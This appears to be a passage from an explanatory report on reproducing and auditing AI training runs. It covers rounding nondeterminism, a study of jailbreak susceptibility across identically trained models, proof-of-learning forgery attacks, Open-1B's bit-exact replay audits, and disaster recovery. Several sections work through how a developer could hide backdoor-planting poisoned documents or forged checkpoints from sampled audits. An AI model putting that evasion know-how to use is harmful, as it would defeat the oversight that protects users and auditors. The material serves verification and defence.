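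| Degree | What has to match | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise reproducibility | Every bit of the weights, even on a different kind of hardware | Audit |
| Determinism | Every bit of the weights, each time on the same machine and software | Debugging |
| Statistical equivalence | Test scores, within the spread of repeated runs | Confirming a scientific result |
| Functional equivalence | Performance at the job, to a standard the owner sets | Restoring a service |

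Bitwise reproducibility and determinism both assume the same data, code, settings and random seeds. Two matching hashes are enough to prove either.

An auditor needs a rerun to reproduce the model's weights bit for bit because tampering may barely affect the model's scores. If an honest rerun gives slightly different weights, the auditor can't tell whether rounding or a few hundred poisoned documents caused the difference. Deterministic training is enough for an auditor who can use the same kind of machine and software as the developer, but many auditors can't.

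An engineer who changes one line of code wants to know whether that change affected the results, and can usually keep working on the same machine. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) compares training runs bit by bit to find faults in large production runs. Developers often compare summary figures such as the loss instead, but these are noisy, and a fault may not show up in them until long after it occurred.

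For a scientific claim, an exact copy can be the wrong test. If a researcher reports that a new dataset produces better models, repeating the run bit for bit would also repeat any luck in the original seed. A better test is to train with new seeds and see whether the scores stay within the usual spread. With n earlier runs that have mean score m and standard deviation s, a common rule accepts a new score x if

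|x − m| ≤ 2s√(1 + 1/n)

Suppose the lender trains its scoring model five times, and the models catch 62.0%, 62.1%, 62.1%, 62.1% and 62.2% of defaults. The mean is 62.1% and s is 0.07, so the rule allows a difference of about 0.15 percentage points. A rebuilt model that caught 62.2% would pass, but one that caught 61.5% would fail. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so a result just outside the limit would be only weak evidence that the rebuild had failed.

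Functional equivalence doesn't require the same data or even the same kind of model. If the lender's vendor withdrew its language model, the lender would need another one that read payslips accurately and quickly enough. An exact copy could even be a bad replacement, since a copy of a poisoned model would include its backdoor.

### How rounding leads to different weights

Computers store most of a model's numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round the result of each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, and a = 100, b = 0.4 and c = 0.4.

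- (a + b) + c: 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding 0.4 again gives 100.4, which rounds to 100.
- a + (b + c): 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Three digits is not an unrealistic example. BF16, a 16-bit format that developers often use for training, keeps between two and three.

Most AI training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working at once. To update a single weight, the training program adds up contributions from many examples. The GPU splits this sum among its cores and then combines the partial results. Some GPU routines combine them in whatever order the cores finish, which can vary from run to run. The total may then differ in its last digit, which slightly changes the updated weight, so the next training step starts from a different model.

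Chang, Kuo and colleagues measured how quickly such differences grow in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). They started three training runs of a billion-weight language model from identical initial weights, with the same seed, code and settings, on the same type of GPU. After one step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed between runs, by about 0.00025% of the size of the weights. By step 100, the difference was about 2%. After a full run of 69,369 steps, the rebuilt model was 94% as far from the original as a model trained from a different seed.

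The lender's scoring model is much less sensitive to small differences between training runs. Its formula normally has a single best set of weights for a given dataset, so those differences shrink as training approaches that set. A large language model has a vast number of roughly equally good sets of weights, and training doesn't steer two runs towards the same one.

### Seeds, software and the number of processors

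Rounding is only one reason two training runs can produce different models. A language model's seed usually sets both its initial weights and the order of its data, so a different seed gives a different model even if the arithmetic is exact.

Software updates can change the order of additions or the way a library approximates a function. The driver, the program that lets a computer control its GPU, may also affect the results. *AgriManager* (2026), a study of language models that manage simulated farms, ran one model on two machines with the same type of GPU but different drivers. The results differed in 6 of 128 simulations.

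The number of processors affects the result because it determines how they divide each sum. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, split a language model across four GPUs instead of two and counted how often its predicted next token changed. With a 4-bit number format, 18 times as many predictions changed as with BF16. Developers are adopting 4-bit formats to make training cheaper, so this problem may get worse.

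Many programs also time several routines and keep the fastest, a process called autotuning. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search on three types of GPU. The selected routine was the same on all three types for only three of nine calculations. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the selected routine for one of the nine.

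Some apparent hardware effects have simpler causes. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard prompt included the current date. Tests that ran past midnight therefore gave the model different inputs, and this alone changed the outputs for up to 37.6% of prompts.

### Repeatable answers from a finished model

A finished model can also give different answers to the same question. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, but a developer can set the "temperature" to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as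 "New York City".

Thinking Machines Lab showed that a language model's answers to the same request vary mainly because of batch size, not because cores finish in a random order, as many people had thought. Answering a question normally involves no additions that depend on that order. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the GPU divides its sums, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. If the lender's vendor runs the language model on a shared server, a smudged figure on a payslip might come out as 3,450 in the morning and 3,460 in the afternoon.

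The fix was to rewrite three kinds of calculation so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described how the developers of SGLang, another program for running language models, had built on this work. They sampled outputs 50 times while varying how the server grouped requests. The ordinary software gave up to 18 different outputs, and the fixed version always gave one. The average slowdown was 34% for two versions of the fix and between 45% and 55% for a third. LMSYS compared its 34% with Thinking Machines Lab's 62%, but the comparison is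 only approximate because the two teams used different workloads.

LMSYS also applied the fix to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Any variation in the answers changes what the model learns next. With further changes to the training software, two runs of a model with 8 billion weights produced identical curves. The fix did not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or models split across more than two GPUs.

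Another approach is to record the conditions of each run instead of changing the software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that unmodified software gave identical results when the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work across GPUs all stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose routines added numbers in the order they arrived. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the GPU's results bit for bit, which could let an auditor check a result without the same GPU. The lender could ask its vendor to log the batch size for every payslip, so the vendor could repeat a disputed reading exactly.

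### The same bits on different processors

Fixing the order of additions doesn't guarantee matching results on different types of GPU, because their specialised multiplication circuits round differently. Cooper and colleagues avoided those circuits by using only basic instructions that follow a common rounding standard, and they chose the order of additions from the size of the calculation alone. On three generations of NVIDIA GPU, their method gave identical bits in all seven test calculations. An earlier method, which reduced rounding errors without fixing the order, did not match across all three GPUs in any of the seven. The new method was 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast. Their method covers most of a language model's arithmetic, but not every step, and they tested it only on models in use.

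Rhyner and colleagues got matching results when training on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. Their method removes rounding from the intermediate sums. In the earlier example, a computer that kept four digits until the end would get 100.8 in either order, then round it to 101. Ordinary GPU arithmetic often has enough spare digits to do this, so their software checks which results are already exact and recalculates the rest.

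A model with 8 billion weights stayed identical on both makers' GPUs for 200 steps of training. On AMD's GPUs, the method made each step take 12% to 60% longer with large inputs, and up to 77% longer with smaller ones. Two hundred steps is a small part of a full training run, but *OPEN-1B*, covered in the next section, reports bitwise reproducibility for an entire run.

In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another trains on them. The two often divide the model across GPUs differently, so they add numbers in different orders and can get slightly different results. Forcing both to add in the same order can cut training speed by up to 91%. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) instead rearranged some sums so that each GPU computed complete results, and converted others to whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. The two programs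 then agreed bit for bit at almost normal speed.

### Deterministic modes in training software

Current training software often has a deterministic mode, which is meant to make repeated runs identical on the same machine and software. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* describes this mode in Primus, the company's training software. The mode turns off autotuning and additions whose order depends on which core finishes first. The user still has to keep the software versions, the number of GPUs and the division of work among them the same.

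Turning on a deterministic mode may not make runs identical. AMD found that runs of DeepSeek-V4 could still differ because the model had its own routines that the mode did not control. A developer should therefore do two short training runs and compare the weights before relying on the mode.

Deterministic modes slow training by widely varying amounts. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, a guide to software for reinforcement learning, gives a typical loss of 10% to 30% of training speed, and more if a second model scores the answers. Rhyner and colleagues cite a reported overhead of only 2% for Megatron Core, a library for training large models. AMD and verl both advise against using these modes for production training. That makes sense for a company that needs to train quickly, but it means that nobody can exactly repeat many of the runs an auditor would most want to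 check.

### When identical training gives different weaknesses

In an October 2026 study, Chang and colleagues tested whether two models with the same training data and safety training have the same weaknesses. They measured these weaknesses using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

Chang and colleagues started with DataDecide, a public collection of language models. For each of 25 training datasets, they took three models with a billion weights whose pretraining (the long initial training on text) differed only in the random seed. They put each model through the same safety training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

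They then collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and used another model to judge which answers were refusals. For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the prompts' success rates on the two models, correcting for chance variation in the answers. A correlation of 1 means that the prompts had the same relative success on both models.

| What the two models had in common | Average correlation |
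|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same dataset, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the dataset nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Which jailbreaks worked depended much more on the pretraining run than on the dataset. The same type of attack was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. The dataset had a larger effect on how often jailbreaks worked overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models.

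To test whether the seed explained why models from the same pretraining run agreed, Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed. The three resulting models had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for models with different seeds on that dataset. Models from the same run agreed because they shared its weights, and reusing the seed was not enough to recreate those weights.

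The models were small by commercial standards and came from a single family. The judge also missed many refusals, so it overstated how often jailbreaks worked. But when Chang and colleagues hand-labelled 1,200 answers from four of the models, models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely than those from different runs.

### Rebuilding the released runs

DataDecide's developers had released the weights, data and code, but no file of training settings. To repeat those runs, Chang and colleagues recovered the settings from the developers' training scripts. They could not match the original type of GPU or the exact version of every library.

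They could check the starting point because the developers had also released the weights from before the first training step, and the rebuilt initial weights matched the released ones exactly. To check the data order, they used the fact that a language model does better on text it has just seen. Smaller released models had a noticeably lower loss on the examples that came most recently in the reconstructed order, which suggested that the order was right.

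A trial run with 150 million weights nevertheless failed the researchers' first test, which required its results on 11 sets of text to stay within 1% of the original's. One result was off by 4.7%. The researchers then started a second trial with identical settings on their own machines, and the two trials differed from each other by at least as much, so the 1% limit was stricter than the training process could meet.

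For the full-size reruns, they used the rule given earlier, with a spread estimated from 75 released models. Both reruns passed easily, averaging 0.581 and 0.578 on ten benchmarks, compared with 0.579 for the released models trained on the same data.

### Whether equal scores are enough

Both reruns reproduced the original model by the standard of statistical equivalence. But their weights were very different from the original's, and their weaknesses matched the original's little better than those of a model trained from another seed. Equal benchmark scores don't show that a replacement will behave like the original in individual cases.

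A model can even closely match the original's scores after being trained from the wrong starting weights. Chang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the later training of OLMo 2 1B, a model from Ai2, the research institute whose scripts they had used. They started from the weights named in its model card, the document that describes a released model. Their version's refusal rates were within three percentage points of the original's on all seven sets of test prompts. But a comparison of the weights showed that the two models disagreed too much on individual prompts because Ai2 had started from a different set of weights in the same online repository.

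When Chang and colleagues used the correct starting weights, agreement on individual prompts rose from 0.81 to 0.95. But refusal rates on one of the seven sets now fell outside the three-point limit, though by no more than the usual variation between runs. The corrected version therefore narrowly failed the test of overall scores that the version with the wrong weights had passed. A signed record with the hash of the starting weights would have avoided the confusion.

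The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose the lender's old and new scoring models each reject 20,000 of the same 100,000 applicants, but only 18,000 applicants are rejected by both. The rejection rate is still 20%, yet 4,000 people get a different decision, with 2,000 losing a loan they would have had and 2,000 gaining one.

The lender should therefore compare the two models applicant by applicant and check whether the changed decisions fall mainly on one group. It should also measure how many decisions change in ordinary retraining with a new seed. If that figure is 0.5%, a replacement that changes 4% needs an explanation. For a language model, the owner should also repeat the security tests, since attacks that failed on the old model may work on the new one.

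### What openness requires

Releasing a model's weights, code and data does not make the model bitwise reproducible. Even if the release includes the settings that DataDecide's lacked, differences in software, hardware and rounding can still change the weights when someone retrains the model. For retraining elsewhere to produce identical weights, the developer has to control or remove these effects before training starts.

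*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) compares this with ordinary software. Projects such as the operating system Debian have spent years on "reproducible builds", which let anyone turn the same source code into an identical program and confirm that nobody tampered with the published version. No widely used definition of open AI guarantees the same for a trained model. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three classes, and the highest calls for the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and logs. Hatta notes that even releasing all 17 of the framework's components might not let someone else produce identical weights.

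The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024, requires less. A developer must release the complete code for training and running the system, the weights, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system with the same or similar data. The developer doesn't have to release the data itself, which may contain personal information or other people's copyrighted work. The definition sets no numerical test of equivalence, so in practice it comes closest to functional equivalence.

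Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy object that a similar dataset can't replace the original, and that the definition doesn't require developers to make their scientific process reproducible. Some members of the Debian community argue that most models meeting the definition would fail Debian's rules for free software.

The lender's case shows why the compromise exists. The lender could publish its code, its 50 weights and a detailed description of its loan histories without exposing two million people's finances. Another bank could then train a similar model on its own customers' data. But no one could use the release to check whether the published weights came from the loan histories the lender described.

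## Replaying a training run to check how a model was made

If training is exactly repeatable, an outsider can check a developer's account of it by redoing part of the work. At each training step, the program uses a batch of data to update the weights and optimiser state. If the developer publishes the data, the code and a hash of the results of every step, an auditor can pick a step, recompute it from the state just before it, and compare hashes. If the hashes match, the developer carried out that step as described. If they don't, something was different, perhaps a batch that included undeclared documents.

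Programmers already check ordinary software this way. Hatta explains that publishing source code doesn't protect users from a compromised build server unless someone can check that the source produces the published program. A signed attestation only partly solves this problem, because its reliability depends on the machine that produced it.

The lender's auditor could replay the entire training run in an hour. Replaying a large language model's whole run would take about as much computation as training it, so an auditor would normally check a sample of steps. Until recently, rounding differences would also have kept the replayed results from matching the originals exactly, so earlier methods accepted approximate matches.

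### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for developers to prove they trained a model, for example when a thief claims a stolen copy as their own. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and the hashes of those examples. A thief who has only the final weights lacks this history, and Jia and colleagues argued that forging it would take at least as much computing as training the model honestly.

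The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and present the stolen weights as a lucky start. The verifier then finds the largest changes between saved checkpoints, retrains those stretches, and accepts each one if

distance(recomputed weights, saved weights) ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance for differences caused by hardware and software. Checking the largest changes saves time, and a forged history is likely to contain a sudden jump.

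A year later, the same seven researchers and Fang showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) that the method was insecure because a forger could exploit both the tolerance and the limited checking.

An attack by another team exploits the tolerance. Suppose the stolen weights are 100 units from a random starting point, and δ is 0.1. The thief invents 2,000 checkpoints in a straight line between the two, each 0.05 units from the next, and supplies training data that barely changes the weights. When the verifier retrains from any checkpoint, the result is within 0.1 units of the next one, so it passes. Fang and colleagues found that a verifier could block this attack by checking shorter stretches with a smaller tolerance. They then devised attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings.

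A forger who knows that the verifier checks only the largest changes can control which stretches of training it checks, for example by making sure the largest changes occur in the honest stretches. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training works.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to check whether a developer had trained a model on the data it declared. The developer gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints. It also has to compute the random seed from the data:

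seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, each d is a training example, ∘ joins hashes end to end, and r is a short random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of an example changes both completely, so the developer can't easily construct a false dataset that leads to weights it already has.

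The verifier also uses the fact that a language model temporarily does better on text it has just seen. For an example d and weights W, Choi and colleagues define

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

If the developer trained on d between checkpoints 7 and 8, this number should jump at checkpoint 8. The verifier can test 1% of the data this way. Together with the seed check, this adds about 1.3% to the computation required for the original run.

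Choi and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights. In one simulated fraud, a developer joined the start of one training run to the end of another to hide the data used early in the second run. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorized the text from the first run.

Undeclared data was harder to detect. Memorisation tests can't reveal it, because the verifier doesn't know what text to test. Retraining exposed it when the simulated developer added 5% computer code to one stretch of training. But smaller additions can fall within the tolerance or in a stretch that nobody retrains. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not yet detect a backdoor planted with a small amount of data.

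*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out two more limits. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows all the data in advance. It also requires the developer to show the verifier its confidential data, weights and code. The paper also raises the question of how a developer could prove that it did not use a particular dataset. Exact replay can prove this for datasets that can be published, because if every step matches, the developer used only the data it declared.

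### How Open-1B made training exactly repeatable

In September 2026, the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained it so that anyone could recompute a training step on a different kind of processor and get the same bits.

Gensyn's software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every processor. It also removes smaller differences between processors, such as how they compute a × b + c. Some round only the final result, while others also round the product. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 if the processor rounds only the final result, but 0 if it first rounds the product to 1.02. RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes other processors do the same. It calculates each random number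 directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how the processor divides the work.

The data also has to arrive in the same order. Gensyn turned its documents into a single numbered sequence of 4,096-token text windows. The seed determines which source supplies the next document and the order of documents within each source. With R GPUs, GPU r processes every window m for which m mod R = r. Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU processes each window, but not the order of the windows.

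At each step, the GPUs add together their gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust the weights. With ordinary software, the order of addition may depend on the number of GPUs. Gensyn fixed the order, both within each machine and between machines.

The cluster computed a hash of the data, gradients, weights and optimiser state after every step, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Engineering problems interrupted the run, so Gensyn completed it in seven parts. After each restart, Gensyn compared the hashes of repeated steps with the earlier ones. This tested whether the cluster could reproduce its own results bit for bit, but not whether other hardware could.

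### The audit of one step

Suppose an auditor with a single GPU wants to check step 50,001, which comes just after a checkpoint. The original cluster had six machines with eight GPUs each, so the auditor's GPU has to do the work of 48 GPUs in turn:

1. The auditor downloads the checkpoint from step 50,000, including the optimiser state, and confirms that its hash matches the published one.
2. The audit program rebuilds the data sequence and takes the 1,152 windows that belong to this step.
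3. It processes the 24 windows that went to the first GPU, four at a time, and averages the gradients. It then does the same for the other 47 GPUs.
4. It adds the gradients in the cluster's order. Within each machine, it goes from the first GPU to the eighth. It then combines the six machines as ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6).
5. It divides the total to get the average gradient and uses the optimiser to update the weights.
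6. It hashes the results and compares them with the published hash for step 50,001.

If Gensyn had added undeclared documents to this step, the published hash would come from weights trained on them and would not match the auditor's. Gensyn could instead publish the hash that the step would have produced without those documents, but then the hashes for the next step would not match, because the cluster would have started it from different weights.

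Every step after the altered one can match its replay perfectly, because each starts from the altered weights and follows the declared procedure. An auditor who checks only the final 10,000 steps would therefore find nothing wrong.

Most steps take more computation to audit than step 50,001, which comes right after the checkpoint at step 50,000. To check step 50,050, the auditor has to replay 50 steps from that checkpoint. It therefore makes sense to audit a whole stretch between two checkpoints.

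### The cost of exact repeatability

Gensyn trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. With 48 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, this took 29.5 days, including interruptions. Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with a fast version of PyTorch, a common training library, on the same model design:

| Hardware | PyTorch, tokens per second | Gensyn's software, tokens per second | Slowdown |
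|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, 8 GPUs | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
| Six machines, 48 GPUs | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

The gap narrows with six machines because PyTorch spends a larger share of its time waiting for the cluster's slow network. These speeds exclude hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, a slowdown of about 6.7 times. PyTorch could have trained on the same amount of text in about four days. Gensyn hopes to remove most of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

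Gensyn also gave up some model quality by using 8-bit integers for much of the arithmetic, because 16-bit numbers would have made its software even slower. The finished model's loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the 16-bit PyTorch version, which corresponds to about 22% higher perplexity.

Few companies would accept a fivefold slowdown on a $100 million training run. But the method by Rhyner and colleagues, described in the previous section, caused a much smaller slowdown in a short test, so exact repeatability may not have to slow training as much as it did for Open-1B.

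An auditor's costs follow from the one-machine figure. Eight GPUs process 42,100 tokens per second, so one H100 should manage about 5,260. Most steps contain 4,718,592 tokens, which would take

4,718,592 / 5,260 ≈ 900 seconds, or 15 minutes

The whole run would take about 880 days. Gensyn therefore suggests that many auditors share the work. If 810 people each used one H100 to replay a different stretch of 100 steps, they could check the entire run in a little over a day. People with ordinary gaming GPUs would probably need longer.

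### Gensyn's stake in the result

Gensyn wrote the paper about its own model, and RepOps is proprietary. The company also has a commercial interest in the technology. Gensyn's *Verde* describes a planned market in which people rent computing power from strangers and use RepOps to check the work.

Outsiders can still test Gensyn's central claim by replaying steps on their own hardware. However, if they use RepOps, any fault in the library will affect the replay in the same way as the original run. Gensyn found such a fault in an earlier run, when part of its software wrongly produced gradients of zero. A replay with the same software would have reproduced the error and matched every hash. A separate team could reduce this risk by writing its own software that follows the same arithmetic rules.

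### The chance of catching a cheat

Suppose auditors replay a random fraction f of the steps, and the developer altered k of them. The chance that they catch at least one altered step is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^k

If they check 1% of the steps, the chances are:

| Altered steps | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 25 | 22% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 250 | 92% |

The auditors have to choose their sample after the developer has published all the hashes. Otherwise, the developer could cheat on the steps it knows nobody will check.

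Open-1B's documents average 1,356 tokens, so a typical step contains about 3,480 of them. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would fill about 9% of one step. A developer who put them all in one step would have a 99% chance of escaping a 1% audit. The backdoor might be weaker, though, because the program updates the weights only once per step. Spreading the documents over 25 steps might strengthen it but would raise the chance of detection to 22%.

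A cheating developer could also skip the documents and replace the weights between two steps. A very different replacement would make the distance between two published checkpoints unusually large, so auditors should replay the stretches of training where the weights changed most, as in proof-of-learning, along with a random sample. Even then, they could miss a small edit that adds a backdoor.

When auditors check whole stretches, their chance of catching altered steps also depends on how those steps are spread out. Open-1B has about 810 stretches of up to 100 steps, so a 1% audit covers eight. If 250 altered steps were in 250 different stretches, the auditors would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the developer put them all in three stretches, the chance would fall to about 3%.

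Auditors are more likely to catch an altered step if they coordinate. If 100 auditors each check a different 1% of the run, they cover all of it, whereas if each picks 1% at random, any particular step has only a 63% chance of being checked. They also need to guard against false reports, since the developer could pose as an auditor and claim that an altered stretch matched. Assigning several unrelated people to each stretch would help.

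### Proofs that keep the data secret

Public replay would not work for the lender, because it cannot publish two million people's finances. The lender could instead let a trusted auditor replay the run on its own premises, or use a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic method for proving that a computation was correct without revealing the private data used in it.

The developer first publishes a commitment to its data, which reveals nothing about the contents but prevents the developer from changing them later. The developer then expresses each training step as a set of equations and produces a short proof that the committed data satisfies them. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the data, but producing it takes a lot of computation.

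Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, reduce this burden by proving only the further training of an existing model. They leave the model's weights unchanged and train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Producing a proof took 16.8 seconds per training step with smaller adapters and 31.2 seconds with larger ones. At the faster rate, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in under 0.2 seconds. The method slightly worsened the model, raising its perplexity by 2% to 3%.

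Their system can also prove that the training followed certain rules about the data. In one test, the rule capped medical examples at 5% of each pass through the data. The lender could use a similar rule to prove that it had limited the share of records from a broker. But the proof covers only the new training, so it would not reveal a backdoor in the original model.

Proving a full training step takes much longer. In the comparison of earlier systems in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove a single step for an image model with 10.1 million weights. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, Open-1B would take about 39 hours to prove per step and about 360 years for the whole run, whereas one GPU can replay a step in about 15 minutes.

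The lender's scoring formula is a much better candidate because it is a logistic regression, a simple type of model that one of the systems in the comparison was designed for. For a model with about 1,000 weights, that system needed about an hour to prepare the commitments and 10 minutes to produce the proof. The lender's model has only 50 weights, but its two million applications could make the proof slower.

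Despite the words "proof of training" in the paper's title, Liang and colleagues' own system proves how well a finished model does on a test. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer can't tailor the model to the test or swap in a better one. The proof doesn't show what data the developer used to train the model. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, Liang and colleagues estimate that the main calculations would take 41 to 59 seconds to prove.

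### Whether the declared data is harmless

A perfect replay shows which data produced a model, but not whether that data was safe. If the lender trains on the broker's false record for loan B, an auditor who replays the run will use the same record, and every hash will match.

Open-1B has the same weakness. About 80% of its training data came from two public collections of web pages, and Gensyn relied largely on the collections' creators to filter them. If someone had planted poisoned pages that passed those filters, even an audit of every step would not reveal them. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that auditing doesn't remove biases from a model, but it shows people exactly which data to examine. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't help with this because it hides the data from outsiders who might spot a problem.

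The audit of Open-1B also covers only pretraining. If a company trained the model further to make it a useful assistant, auditors would need to replay that training as well.

An exact record of the data makes Banerjee's proposed search for backdoors more useful, because the investigator knows that the developer left out no training text. The search doesn't need exact repeatability, so it could use ordinary software. It would need a third of the computing used for training with PyTorch, or about 33 hours on the same 48 GPUs.

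## Rebuilding a chain after loss or compromise

An owner who has to rebuild a model after an accident or an attack needs its saved training data, code and checkpoints, the same files an auditor needs to replay the training run. The right procedure depends on which files survive and whether the owner can still trust them.

| What happened | Example at the lender | Where the rebuild starts | Main danger |
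|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | A fire destroys the servers | The latest good copy | Something had no copy, or the copy won't open |
| Tampering | An intruder changes repayment records | The last copy from before the intrusion | Restoring the altered version |
| Missing records | An analyst trained a model years ago and left no notes | Whatever evidence remains | Mistaking a guess for a record |

The lender should find out what happened before it restores anything, because the cause affects which copy it should use. The newest copy is usually the best one after a fire, but after an intrusion it may already contain the attacker's changes. A gang that locks the lender's files for ransom may have been inside its systems for weeks beforehand. If the lender can't tell what happened, it should assume tampering.

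### The fire in Daejeon

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were moving batteries out of a server room. All 709 systems at the centre stopped, and the last came back 95 days later, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (National AI Strategy Committee, 2026).

The fire directly damaged 96 systems, including G-Drive, where 125,000 officials stored their work. Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reported that G-Drive had no backup and that its 858 terabytes were permanently lost. According to GovTech's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*, G-Drive was allegedly not backed up because it was too large to copy. But 858 terabytes is only about 7 gigabytes per official. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, a second copy would have cost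 about $206,000 a year.

Officials believed that final reports had survived, because staff also filed documents for approval in another system. If so, the main loss was drafts and working files. An AI developer's shared drive holds similar material, such as one-off cleaning scripts and notes on failed experiments, which people often overlook until they have to rebuild the model.

TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reported that the other 95 systems did have backups. However, an official at the centre told the committee that restoring them by hand and buying new equipment took a long time. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reported that only 28 of the 647 systems counted at the time had a second server elsewhere that could take over, and none of those 28 was among the 96.

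The centre also restored systems in the wrong order. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that state auditors found it had set no target recovery times for different levels of system. It began with the worst-damaged rooms instead of the most important services, and 12 of the 58 top-priority systems took more than three weeks to return. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that the auditors estimated the damage at 351.1 billion won, nearly six times the centre's own figure, although they also counted social costs.

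Recovery planners usually set two targets for each system. The recovery time objective is the longest the service can be down. The recovery point objective is how much recent data the owner can tolerate losing, measured in time. The committee proposed a recovery time of at most one hour for the country's most important systems and one to five days for major administrative ones. It cited an existing Korean rule of three hours for the core business of financial companies.

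The lender might set a target of three hours for restoring applicant scoring, since a saved copy of its tiny model can run on a rented server. It could allow a month to restore its ability to retrain the model. Short targets are expensive. South Korea budgeted 212 billion won to give 13 systems two live sites each and 94 billion won to give 121 other systems a copy of their data elsewhere, which makes the live sites about 21 times as expensive per system.

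### What to save beforehand

| What to save | What people tend to leave out |
|---|---|
| Data snapshots | The raw data, if they have a cleaned version |
| Preparation and training code | Last-minute changes that nobody committed |
| Manifest | Settings that nobody changed from their defaults |
| Software environment | The packages themselves, as opposed to a list of names |
| Seeds | Every source of randomness except the main one |
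| Checkpoints | The optimiser's state and the position in the data |
| Test sets | The program that computes the scores |
| Keys | Old public keys, needed to check old signatures |
| Recovery instructions | A copy on paper |

The lender should name each data snapshot by its hash. A file called "training_final_v2" may have changed since someone last used it, but a manifest that lists the training set as c83a can refer to only one version. An employee who restores the file can check it by hashing it again and comparing the result with its name. Identical files have identical names, so the lender doesn't have to store unchanged data twice.

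A **manifest** lists every input to a training run with its version and hash. Sirivella, Newaz and Melo (2026) give a good example in *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation*, a study of small models that write code. They recorded the exact versions of 129 software packages, the type of GPU, the seeds, and one SHA-256 hash covering the training, validation and test data along with the record of how they built it. The hash was essential because the public dataset they started from had no version number. They trained each model with three seeds and looked for results that held across all three, rather than promising that a rerun would match bit for bit.

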